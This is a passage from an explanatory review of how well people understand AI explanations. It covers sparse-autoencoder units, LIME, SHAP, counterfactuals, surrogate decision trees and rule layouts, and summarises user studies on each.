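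All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is the same size. Only ViT-S and ViT-B can be used to compare sizes. ViT-B, the larger of the two, did better on both measures in the table, but one pair can't establish a trend. These results suggest that how a model learns may matter more than its size. Across the six models, scores were higher when units responded to small, well-defined areas, and had no clear link to performance on other tasks.

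DINOv2 inspired the most confidence and had the lowest scores in the other two columns, so confidence was again a poor guide to understanding.

The click measure also has limits. Participants had to say where a unit responded but were never asked whether it responded at all. The researchers also had to estimate the correct location with a heatmap method, though a second method produced broadly the same ranking of models.

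### Reading a language model through its top passages

Researchers interpret the units of language models in much the same way. They run a large collection of text through the model, record how strongly a unit responds to each token (a word or part of a word), and read the passages with the strongest responses. Often they also give these passages to another language model, which writes a short label for the unit.

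Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built *ConceptViz*, a tool for exploring such units. It uses Gemma-2-2b, Google's 26-layer language model. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder turns 2,304 values into 16,384 units. The example passages come from a collection of 36,864, each 128 tokens long. GPT-4o-mini writes the labels.

That is about 4.7 million tokens. If a unit responds to 1% of them, it responds about 47,000 times, and the top ten passages show about one in 4,700 of those responses. They are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a unit responds to the word "plant" for both greenery and factories, but slightly more strongly for greenery. The top ten passages could all be about gardens even if half of the unit's responses came from factories. A reader who labelled the unit "gardens" could not tell from those passages that the label was wrong.

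Li and colleagues show related problems with real units. One unit responded mainly to the word "plant" itself, as well as to its botanical meaning, and its automatic label did not fully capture this. Two others looked like superhero units. When the researchers tried names of their own, one responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. They concluded that it stood for characters from entertainment franchises, while the other stood for heroes in general. Another unit responded to names such as Superman and Batman, but its top passages covered many unrelated subjects.

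Trying new names separated the two superhero units more directly than reading more of the passages with the strongest responses would have. ConceptViz also shows passages with weaker responses, and lets users strengthen or weaken a unit to see how the model's writing changes. When one superhero unit was strengthened, the model completed "My favorite hero is" with names such as Dr. Strange. At lower settings, it wrote about characters in more general terms.

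Twelve computer science students tried the tool in sessions of about 80 minutes. All had done research with language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After an introduction, they looked for the unit most relevant to "negative emotions", then explored a subject of their choice. On a five-point scale, they rated the detailed view 4.42 on average for helping them understand a unit's meaning, and the tool 4.33 for being easy to learn.

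The study had no comparison group using a simpler tool, and its results consist of ratings and interview comments. These show that the students liked working with ConceptViz, but the ratings don't show whether students found the right unit for negative emotions.

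## Which explanations are understood best, and does the answer change between tables, images and text?

No type of explanation is understood best in every experiment. Results for tables, images and text are hard to compare, partly because explanations refer to columns in tables, regions in images and words in text.

### Columns, regions and words

The columns of a table have names, but a single pixel means nothing to a reader. A word has a meaning, but the words around it can reverse that meaning, as "not" does in "not good".

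The number of scores for an image depends on how coarsely the method groups its pixels. The table shows this for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total).

| Unit | Number of scores | Average pixels per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 50,176 | 1 |
| Square patch of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 | 256 |
| Region of similar pixels, fine division | 50 | 1,004 |
| Region of similar pixels, coarse division | 11 | 4,561 |

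The fine division has the same number of regions as *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) used for one of the methods it compared. The coarse division has the same number as an example photograph of a husky in *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020).

Eleven scores are few enough to read, but each covers a large area. A ball of 2,000 pixels would fill less than half of an average region, so a high score could be due to the ball or the grass around it. With square patches, the ball's importance would be split among at least eight scores. Sokol and Flach suggest letting users merge regions until each one shows something they recognize.

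Methods such as LIME and SHAP also have to remove a unit to score it, which is easier for some data types than for others. A program can delete a word from a text because many text classifiers accept inputs of any length. In an image, it has to replace the region with other pixels, and the choice of replacement affects the score.

In the husky example, a neural network gave the class "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%. Sokol and Flach then hid everything except the region with the highest LIME score. When they filled each hidden region with its own average color, the probability was still 77%. When they used black, it fell to 9%, below that of "Siberian husky". One reason for the difference is that snow filled with its average color still looks like snow, so using average colors may underestimate how much a model relies on the background.

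Neighboring regions also contain overlapping information. The two most important regions had LIME scores of 0.41 and 0.33, but when the first was already visible, uncovering the second raised the probability only from 77% to 81%, much less than a reader who added up the scores would have expected.

Tables have named columns, but software often divides their numbers into ranges before scoring them. A score may then apply to "income between $30,000 and $50,000" rather than to income itself, so a reader can't use it to tell what would happen if the income rose from $31,000 to $49,000.

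### Three ways to score "not good"

Suppose a model rates film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and gives "The film is not good" a rating of −0.6. Deleting only "not" raises the rating to 0.8. Deleting only "good", or both words, raises it to 0. These four ratings lead to different explanations, depending on the unit of text each one uses.

| Unit | Scores |
|---|---|
| Single words | "not" −0.7, "good" +0.1 |
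| Phrase | "not good" −0.6 |
| Words and their interaction | "not" 0, "good" +0.8, the two together −1.4 |

The first row gives Shapley values. "Good" adds 0.8 if revealed first and subtracts 0.6 if revealed after "not", averaging 0.1. "Not" adds nothing if revealed first and subtracts 1.4 if revealed after "good", averaging −0.7.

All three explanations add up to −0.6, but they don't help equally with a new sentence. The word scores make "not" look strongly negative, but if the model rates another review −0.8 with "bad" alone and 0.4 with "not bad", "not" gets a score of +0.6 in that review. The phrase score avoids this mistake but doesn't show what either word contributes. Only the interaction score shows that "good" is positive and that "not" reverses it.

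Even a 20-word review has 190 pairs of words to score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking case where pairs are still worth showing. The name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and its evidence. Separate scores for each word can highlight the name in both places but can't show that the model connected the two.

### Predicting a model from text and from tables

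Hase and Bansal tested the same five explanation methods on film reviews and census records. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and excluded three. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with a new method and dataset, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses in total.

Each test used LIME, Anchors, the prototype model, Decision Boundary, or a combination of all four. Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the model's output flipped.

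The table shows how much students' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The numbers after ± are 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both kinds of simulation test, and the last two combine both data types.

| Method | Text | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
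| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty results are statistically significant: LIME's gain on tables and the prototypes' gain in counterfactual simulation. Even if no method had any effect, we would expect about one significant result among twenty.

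The data don't establish that LIME helps with tables but not with text, because both estimates are so uncertain. The difference between them is 10.3 points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 23 if we treat the two groups as independent. LIME may well work better on tables, but it could also work equally well on both.

The result for prototypes may depend on the task. In the counterfactual test, students could see the explanation next to the original input, while in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from earlier examples. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them alongside the input.

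Two reviews show why text was difficult. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and students had to predict its output after "sucks" became "bothers" and a few other words changed. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive scores and "sucks" a negative one. Since the positive words remained and "bothers" resembles "sucks", a reader could infer that the model would still rate the review as positive. With LIME or prototypes, five of six answers were correct, up from three.

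The second review praised a "bittersweet film" that was "rich with human events". In the edited version, the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the model's output changed to negative. The Anchors rule required only that the review contain "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME scored five words, all below 0.04, so none seemed able to change the output. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

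The program that edited the reviews often produced unnatural wording, such as "vibrant with devoid events". This may have made the text test harder for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

### Higher ratings for tables

Students in the same experiment also rated most explanations higher for tables than for text. The exception was prototypes, which averaged 4.2 for tables and 4.5 for text on the seven-point scale. LIME had the highest average rating for both, at 5.4 for tables and 4.8 for text.

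High ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. The combined explanations had the second-highest rating for tables, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, a rating of five rather than four was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points for tables, and between −2.9 and +5.2 for text. These ranges are consistent with a modest link in either direction, or none.

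*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020) also found higher ratings for tables. Its 20 participants were researchers or postgraduate students in AI and related fields. Each saw 18 cases and rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand, how well they revealed the model's logic, their size and their relevance.

| Method | What it shows | Tables | Text |
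|---|---|---|---|
| CIE, the researchers' own method | Groups of feature values linked to a class, with a confidence score | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| LIME | Feature scores | 2.91 | 2.74 |
| MUSE | If-then rules | 2.24 | 1.24 |

Moradi and Samwald conclude that text classifiers are harder to explain in an understandable way. But for the first two methods, the gap is less than 0.2 points, and they report no test of whether it could be due to chance. The gap is much larger for MUSE, which builds rules from frequent feature values. Frequent words usually indicate little about a text's topic, so MUSE's low rating for text may reflect poorly chosen words in its rules.

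The tasks differed too. One text dataset sorted questions into 50 classes, while the tables had only two or three. The models for text and tables were also of different kinds, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Before seeing any explanation, students in that experiment correctly predicted 70.7% of model outputs for census records but only 62.7% for film reviews. Explanations can't account for this gap, which could come from the data type, the models or what the students already knew about incomes and films.

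Researchers could isolate the effect of data type by presenting the same facts in two forms. The three-condition loan model could receive an application as a table with columns for income, job and payment record, or as a short letter with the same details. If the model, its decisions and the readers' knowledge stayed the same, any difference in the readers' accuracy would come from the form of the input.

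### What people wrongly infer

Readers can understand what an explanation shows and still draw conclusions that don't follow from it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a decision tree and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression. Both types of model predicted the risk of a disease from up to seven health measurements.

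Each participant saw four types of explanation, each about a different disease and patient. For each type, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", so random guessing would be right a third of the time. One statement could be judged from the explanation. The other couldn't, so its correct answer was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Form | Correct on what it shows | Correctly answered "cannot infer" |
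|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | Plot of how two features affect the output | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | Bar chart for the whole model | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | Sentence giving a change that would alter the output | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | Tree diagram, or equation with a table of weights | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the study's regression estimates. Most people did worse than guessing on the second kind of statement. One such statement was that higher BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Participants couldn't check this from the bar chart, which showed how much each feature mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Many may have relied on their medical knowledge instead, since the statement sounds plausible.

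People who wrongly drew conclusions from the bar chart were significantly more confident than those who recognized its limits. The same was true when people saw the model itself.

Xuan and colleagues have weaker evidence than it looks for their conclusion that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead. On the second kind of statement, only counterfactuals differed significantly from the model itself. People who understood more of what the explanations showed also weren't significantly worse at recognizing what was missing.

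The ranking in the table doesn't compare explanation types alone either, because each type had its own format and its own questions. Reading a value off a plot may be easier than following an equation, whatever the content. The study does show that a test should include questions an explanation can't answer. With only questions the explanations could answer, a bar chart would have looked clearly better than a counterfactual.

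### Sentences, heatmaps and trees in a simulated car

More recent comparisons cover more types of explanation but test different skills. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), Silva, Schrum and colleagues had 30 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a colored map over the camera image or a decision tree.

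About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained an irrelevant reason, such as the weather, which participants had learned to watch for. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the results apply to the format of explanations, not to any method for generating them.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference | Sentences first, maps second, trees last |
| Accepting wrong suggestions | Significantly less often with sentences than with maps |
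| Time to decide | Significantly longer with trees than with the other two |
| Several mistakes in a row | Significantly fewer with trees than with the other two |

In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people did best with decision trees when they had to work out a model's output. Here, they instead had to spot a reason that didn't belong. Sentences may have an advantage in this task because they name ideas instead of marking image regions. The word "weather" is easy to notice in a sentence, whereas a colored patch of sky has no label.

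People did not perform best with the type of explanation they preferred. In a second experiment with 60 people, software chose the type for each participant. Participants accepted significantly more wrong suggestions when the software followed only their preferences than when it also considered their past mistakes. But using both did not produce significantly different results from showing everyone sentences.

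### Rules and counterfactuals for loan decisions

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared explanation types on tabular data. Its 288 participants practised on eight loan requests with feedback, then decided whether to approve eight more. One group had no help, and another saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw the same AI information plus one type of explanation: three similar cases, SHAP scores, an Anchors rule or three counterfactuals.

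No group was significantly more accurate at the study's strict threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by SHAP scores (p = 0.035). The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect on behavior. High confidence made the odds of a participant agreeing with the AI about 3.4 times as high.

In a follow-up analysis, counterfactuals were associated with more accurate decisions (p = 0.0015), although participants found them less understandable. If we combine the estimates in the usual way, almost all of this gain came from requests where the AI was wrong. Counterfactuals may have made people more willing to question the AI, which would fit with Xuan and colleagues' finding that people read less into counterfactuals. But the analysis was unplanned, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

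A decision counted as correct if it matched the loan's true outcome, not the AI's prediction. As in the HIVE experiments on birds, the results therefore measure how well people caught the AI's mistakes more than how well they understood its explanations.

### Can a picture make a long rule readable?

Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree explains one prediction with a small decision tree that imitates the black box. For an image, each fork depends on whether a certain region is visible. Sokol and Flach argue that rules from such a tree stay comprehensible at any length for images and text, but not for tables.

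One of their examples is a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, divided into eight regions. According to one rule from the tree, the network classifies the image as a Labrador retriever with 99% confidence when four particular regions are visible and the other four are hidden. Written as logic, this rule has eight conditions, but it can also be shown as the photograph with four regions blacked out. Rules for text can be shown the same way if the software deletes words. A rule can't have more conditions than the input has regions or words, so it always fits into one picture or one passage.

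This works well for a rule that mentions every region, because such a rule describes exactly one picture. Shorter rules are harder to show. A rule about three of the eight regions leaves the other five free, so it covers 2⁵ = 32 versions of the photograph. Sokol and Flach mark irrelevant regions in blue in their tree diagram, so the reader has to distinguish between regions that must be visible, must be hidden or don't matter.

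Another problem with text is that a deleted word leaves no trace. Suppose a rule classifies a review as positive if it contains "good" and doesn't contain "not". Deleting "not" from "The film is not good" leaves "The film is good", an ordinary sentence from which nobody could tell that the absence of "not" is part of the rule. Crossing the word out instead would solve this but make the text slightly longer.

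People may be able to read each rule without being able to take in all of them. The tree may need 2⁸ = 256 leaves to match the black box on every combination of eight image regions, and more than a million for a 20-word review.

The contrast with tables is also less sharp than it seems. Ana's loan application could appear as a form with the unnecessary fields greyed out, much like a masked photograph. The main difficulty is showing rules about ranges, such as "income above $40,000", because a form shows only one income.

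Sokol and Flach ran a pilot study with eight participants, six of whom had a background in machine learning. The images had only three regions, each showing one object, such as a cat, a dog or a ball. Participants saw LIME scores or a tree of depth three, and said how the presence of one object affected the model's confidence in another. The study did not test whether people can read long rules shown as masked images.

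The eight participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME, yet all of them rated the tree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy. The result supports the idea that a tree can show relationships between regions that separate scores do not show. Because the sample and the trees were so small, the study provides little evidence about longer explanations.

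### Naming the object or predicting the model

MorphoSHAP, from Prabhakaran and colleagues, is meant to give image regions something like the column names in a table. It finds connected areas that are brighter or darker than their surroundings, including small shapes nested inside larger ones. It labels each shape with one of eight sizes and one of six geometric types, such as circle, rectangle or elongated, and then estimates its Shapley value. The result can be a heatmap, a bar chart or a sentence stating, for example, that a large elongated structure and a small circular one supported the prediction.

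MorphoSHAP can also summarize which shapes support a class across a whole dataset, because the labels mean the same thing in every image. But a "small circle" could be an eye, a wheel or a clock face, so readers still need the picture. The labels can also be wrong. On 493 photographs of traffic signs, whose true shapes are known, the best version of MorphoSHAP found and correctly named the shape in 74% of cases.

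Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 43 people, using photographs from 150 classes. Participants saw a heatmap and a copy of the photograph showing only the most important area, which was the same size for all four methods. They chose what the object was from four classes or answered "not sure". Afterwards, they saw the whole photograph with all four heatmaps and picked the one or two that explained it best.

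| Method | Object named correctly | Chosen as a best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| SHAP-BPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | – |

The paper calls the first task forward simulation, but participants named the object in the photograph instead of predicting the model's output. If a model labels a husky as a wolf, a participant who answers "husky" has identified the animal correctly but failed to predict the model's output.

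The task can even penalize an accurate explanation. If the model recognized the wolf by the snow around it, a faithful heatmap would reveal only snow, and hardly anyone could name the animal. A less faithful heatmap showing the animal's face would score much better. The results therefore show which methods reveal parts of an object that people can recognize from prior knowledge.

MorphoSHAP also had the shortest median decision time, 6.8 seconds, but the time differences between methods were not statistically significant. Its clearest advantage was that participants preferred its heatmaps, choosing them about four times as often as those from Grad-CAM, although they had named the most objects with Grad-CAM.

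## How can a large explanation be made easier to read?

Once designers have chosen a type of explanation, they can make it easier to read by shortening it, using more familiar features or changing its layout. The first two change what readers learn about the model, but a new layout can leave the content intact.

### Putting a price on size

An algorithm that only tries to match a model as closely as possible has no reason to keep its surrogate tree small. A common remedy is to charge for each leaf, so that the algorithm looks for the tree *T* with the lowest value of

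$$\text{error}(T)+\lambda\cdot\text{leaves}(T).$$

The error is 1 minus the tree's fidelity, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. For the eleven-condition loan model, the surrogate with 20 leaves has an error of 25.0% and the one with 70 leaves has an error of 19.1%, so the choice between them depends on λ.

| Price per leaf | Total for 20 leaves | Total for 70 leaves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.250 + 0.020 = 0.270 | 0.191 + 0.070 = 0.261 | 70 leaves |
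| 0.002 | 0.250 + 0.040 = 0.290 | 0.191 + 0.140 = 0.331 | 20 leaves |

The choice switches from the larger tree to the smaller one at a penalty of about 0.0012 per leaf, because the larger tree's 50 extra leaves reduce the error by 5.9 percentage points. The right penalty depends on how accurately people read the trees. Readers who never misread the smaller tree do better with the larger one only if they misread it in less than about 10% of cases.

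In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) describe such penalties in terms of probability. The algorithm searches for the model *M* that maximizes *p*(*X*|*M*) *p*(*M*), where *X* is the data and *p*(*M*) is the prior, the probability assigned to each model before seeing the data. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so a prior that shrinks by the same factor with every leaf becomes a fixed penalty per leaf. For weighted sums, a similar penalty on the weights pushes many of them to zero.

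Pruning replaces whole branches of a finished tree with single leaves. Suppose a program removes both questions about payment records from the six-leaf tree for the original loan model. Applicants with a high income but no steady job now share one leaf, and those with a steady job but a low income share another. Approval would be right for half of each group, and refusal for the other half. If the program approves the first group and refuses the second, the question about the job no longer makes a difference and can be removed too. That leaves only the earlier surrogate, "approve if income is high", which has a fidelity of 75% and would lead a reader to think that missed payments don't matter.

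Most of the evidence that penalties and pruning help people is indirect. It comes from experiments such as the animal survey, which compared trees of different sizes but did not test the methods used to shorten them. Lage and colleagues also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees.

### Choosing models by testing people

Which of two trees is simpler can depend on how size is measured. One tree might have eight leaves, all three forks deep, and another six leaves at depths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. If every leaf receives the same number of cases, the average path is 3 forks in the first tree and 3.3 in the second. A penalty on path length therefore favors the first tree, even though a penalty on the number of leaves would favor the second.

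Lage, Ross and colleagues avoided committing to one measure by building a procedure around human performance:

1. Train many different models and keep those that reach a chosen accuracy.
2. Ask people to predict one model's output for a sample of inputs. The model's score is a fixed maximum time minus the average time people take.
3. Estimate the response times for untested models from those for similar models, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
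4. Test the model with the lowest value of estimated time minus uncertainty, update the estimates and repeat.

Step 4 can select a model with a longer estimated time if that estimate is more uncertain. If one model has an estimated time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6, subtracting the uncertainty gives 18 and 16, so the second model is tested.

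For neural networks, people see a small local surrogate tree. If the output doesn't change anywhere near an input, the procedure counts that input as perfectly easy, because a local tree would have no change to show.

The researchers first ran the procedure without people, replacing the human score with four measures of size: the average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes and the number of features used. The best model by one measure sometimes ranked far down by another. Measuring the right quantity on a few inputs also led to better choices than measuring the wrong one on many. This supports small human tests over precise counts of leaves, as long as the tests measure what matters to the eventual readers.

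In the experiments with people, different measures of size seemed to matter on different datasets, but Lage and colleagues describe these results only as trends. The accuracy threshold limits how much accuracy the procedure can give up for readability. However, the score counts only time, so a tree that people misread quickly could score better than one they read correctly but slowly. The score also covers only one task, predicting single outputs, and the best tree for that task may not be the best for understanding the whole model.

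*Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) also used test scores from hundreds of people to compare how readable models were. The models differed in a setting that ranged from 1 to 700. People were most likely to answer correctly when the setting was 100 or 150, and less likely at lower or higher values. A model that chose its setting automatically did not find the best value, but it performed well without any human testing.

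Testing people on every candidate tree is expensive, so Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, trained a model to predict how well people would understand a tree. They wanted to teach people to classify cases themselves, which requires enough rules to be useful but not so many that they overload learners. They first taught people to recognize suspected cancer with different trees, found that comprehension correlated with characteristics of the trees, and used these results to train the model.

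In further experiments on Crohn's disease, choosing trees with the predictor significantly improved both understanding and classification. This is better evidence than a correlation on the original data because the predictor was tested on a new topic. It might still need new data for loan applicants, since both topics were medical, or for people who keep the tree in front of them.

### Preferring general concepts

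Trees of the same size can differ in how easy their questions are to understand. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) presents Trepan Reloaded, a method that prioritises questions about general concepts. It uses an ontology, a formal description of a subject's concepts and how they relate. For example, the ontology may state that a loan applicant is a kind of person.

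The original Trepan algorithm builds a surrogate tree by choosing the questions that most reduce uncertainty about the black box's output. This reduction is called the information gain, *IG*. Trepan Reloaded multiplies it by a factor that depends on how specific the feature's concept is:

$$IC = 1-\frac{\log s}{\log t},\qquad IG' = (1-IC)\,IG.$$

Here *s* is the number of concepts that the feature's concept covers, and *t* is the number in the whole ontology. In an example with 13 concepts, "entity" covers 12 and "loan applicant" covers two. Their *IC* values are about 0.03 and 0.73, so a question about "entity" would keep 97% of its information gain, while a question about "loan applicant" would keep only 27%.

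Confalonieri and colleagues tested the method on 63 volunteers, mostly students, friends and acquaintances. They used neural networks for loans and heart disease, and extracted a small, a medium and a large tree from each with both methods. The large trees had 21 to 30 forks. Participants worked with trees from both methods without knowing which method had produced each tree.

| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Time, Trepan | Time, Trepan Reloaded |
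|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge whether a statement about the tree is true | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Say what someone could do to change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

The new trees were slightly simpler in structure, but they still had an advantage in the first two tasks when the analysis took this into account. People also made more mistakes with more complex trees, whichever method produced them. The researchers found no sign that the benefit of the ontology depended on how complex the tree was.

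The gains are large, but it is less clear that general concepts caused them. The study used only one tree for each combination of subject, size and method, so peculiarities of individual trees may have contributed. A more general concept in an ontology also isn't necessarily more familiar. The loan ontology treats gender as more general than being married or self-employed, although most people know what "married" and "self-employed" mean.

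The method can also hide important reasons. A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a score of zero and can't appear in the tree, even if the network relies on it heavily. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the new loan trees could not include either. The preference for general concepts also made gender the first question in the small loan tree.

The average fidelity of the loan trees hardly changed, falling from 92.75% to 92.64%, while that of the heart disease trees fell from 89.25% to 88.17%. A tree can thus match nearly as many of the network's outputs while giving applicants quite different reasons, and a designer who checks only fidelity won't notice the difference.

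### Preferring features that people know

Another approach is to ask people which features they understand. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to ask people how well they understood each feature. Fifty-four people gave usable answers about two datasets, one for predicting which customers will leave a phone company and one for predicting who smokes. For each prediction model, the researchers selected the ten most informative features and kept the five that people said they understood best. They compared the resulting models with ones that used the five most informative features.

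Preferring familiar features changed the models' balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points. Surprisingly, people rated hearing in the left ear as the hardest feature in the smoking data, probably because they didn't know the measurement scale. Familiar features could also lead to awkward explanations, such as describing a customer's contract only as "not Month-to-month". Readers did not evaluate these explanations.

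The researchers did test readers in a second study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026). Using about 30 new ratings per feature, they again chose five familiar features from the more informative ones. In the smoking data, age and weight replaced two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine. They trained a random forest, an ensemble of trees, on each set of five features and turned each model's SHAP scores into short texts.

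One group of 59 people rated explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. Another group of 60 saw pairs of explanations for the same case and chose the one they understood better.

| Measure | Phone customers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy with informative features | 75.35% | 75.40% |
| Balanced accuracy with familiar features | 75.25% | 75.54% |
| Rating advantage for familiar features | 1.03 points (p = 0.17) | 0.08 points (p = 0.85) |
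| Choices in favor of familiar features | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |

The difference in ratings was not significant for either dataset, but the preference in direct comparisons was significant for both. These results are compatible because people may notice a small difference only when they see both versions together. Nobody had to answer questions about the model, and Rossberg and colleagues suggest measuring comprehension objectively in future work.

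Choosing familiar features barely reduced accuracy, but limiting the model to five features may have reduced it a lot. Random forests trained on all 24 features of the smoking data had an average balanced accuracy of 83.1%, almost eight points higher than those trained on either set of five. There was no such loss on the phone data. Restricting the model itself to familiar features has an advantage over Trepan Reloaded, because the explanation doesn't leave out features that the model uses. However, it produces a different and possibly less accurate model.

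### Lining up the conditions

A list of rules usually prints conditions one after another, so income may come first in one rule and third in the next. An aligned layout gives each feature its own column. In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) tested whether this helps people read 18 rules with up to three conditions each, drawn from eight features.

The rules predicted a high or low risk of disease. In a pilot study, participants had guessed answers from what they knew about diabetes, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease. They recruited 338 people and analyzed the answers of 303. One group saw an ordinary list, and the other groups saw aligned rules with the values shown as text, small diagrams or both.

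For some questions, people had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a patient. For others, they started from a prediction and had to find, for instance, the most common magnesium value in rules that predicted a high risk. With the ordinary list, people took about 40 seconds on average for both kinds of question.

| Aligned layout | Change in time, finding a prediction | Change in time, finding a pattern |
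|---|---|---|
| Text | −18.4 s | −7.4 s |
| Diagrams | −19.4 s | −11.5 s |
| Both | −18.6 s | −9.9 s |

Alignment alone accounted for nearly all of the time saved in finding a prediction. Diagrams helped a little more when people had to look for a pattern across rules. Accuracy was already high with the ordinary list and differed by at most three percentage points in any group, so the experiment doesn't show that the layout prevents mistakes.

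Aligning rules in a table takes more space. With 18 rules and eight features, the table has 144 cells. At least 90 are empty because no rule has more than three conditions. With more features, the conditions of a single rule can be far apart. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make individual rules harder to read, but their questions mostly required people to compare several rules.

People may also need instructions. Participants in this experiment watched a four-minute tutorial and had to pass a test before they could continue. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a study of explanations for people without technical knowledge, showed rules in a table to some of its first participants, but dropped the table after they found it hard to interpret.

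### Adding importance to rules

A rule lists the conditions that led to an output but doesn't rank them. *FIPER* (Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues, 2024) combines a rule and feature-importance scores in one display. Bars on the left show the SHAP scores, with the largest at the top. On the right, a small chart for each feature shows its values in the data, with a diamond for the present case and a yellow band for the range the rule allows. Users can hide all features not in the rule.

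Fifteen master's students in data science used the rule in three formats: Fiper, plain text and an existing graphical version. They had to list the features in the rule, identify conditions that were insignificant for the prediction and pick the most relevant one, for three cases of increasing difficulty. They made fewer errors with Fiper but took longer. Ten of the 15 preferred it overall.

The comparison's design favored Fiper in two ways. Fiper's bars help answer the questions about relevance directly, while a rule alone doesn't rank its conditions. The plain-text rule was the program's raw output, with conditions such as "purpose=car (new)>0.78", so a clearly written rule might have done better. The study supports adding importance scores for readers who need to know which conditions matter most, but it doesn't show that the scores make the rule itself easier to follow.

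A rule can also leave out the features with the highest scores. In one example from the German credit data, the state of the applicant's bank account and their housing scored highest, but neither was in the rule. If the user hides all features outside the rule, the display becomes much shorter but no longer shows this mismatch.

### Highlighting one case and hiding the rest

Participants in *EUCA* suggested ways to make long explanations manageable. Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people about AI systems that estimate house prices, predict diabetes, drive cars and recognize birds. The researchers showed participants cards with rules, decision trees, feature scores and other explanations, and asked them to select, combine and modify the most useful ones.

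A few participants suggested trimming rules to their upper levels or showing only the rules about their own house. Others wanted to hide feature scores below a threshold and see more detail when needed. The researchers recommend highlighting the parts of a rule set or tree that apply to the present case, which keeps the rest available for comparison.

The study didn't measure whether these suggestions improve understanding, and some comments point to problems. A participant who read a short rule about a bird objected that "it could apply to so many other birds". Another liked the idea of clicking on a feature to open a chart, but added, "I don't think everyone is going to click it". Readers who don't click see only the short explanation and may not know what they are missing.

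A designer can also show several explanations one after another instead of all at once. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared these approaches in a tool for people who build models without programming. The explanations were a ranking of features by how much the model's performance drops when their values are shuffled, plots of how the output changes with one feature, and SHAP scores. Ten participants were new to machine learning and ten were experts.

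In a study by Abarca and colleagues, ten participants generated and analyzed the explanations in sequence, and ten worked with all of them at once. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction (p = 0.38), but with groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference. At least 80% of participants completed each explanation task. These completion rates combine both groups, so they don't show whether the explanations are easier to understand in sequence or all at once.

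### Twelve rules for one applicant

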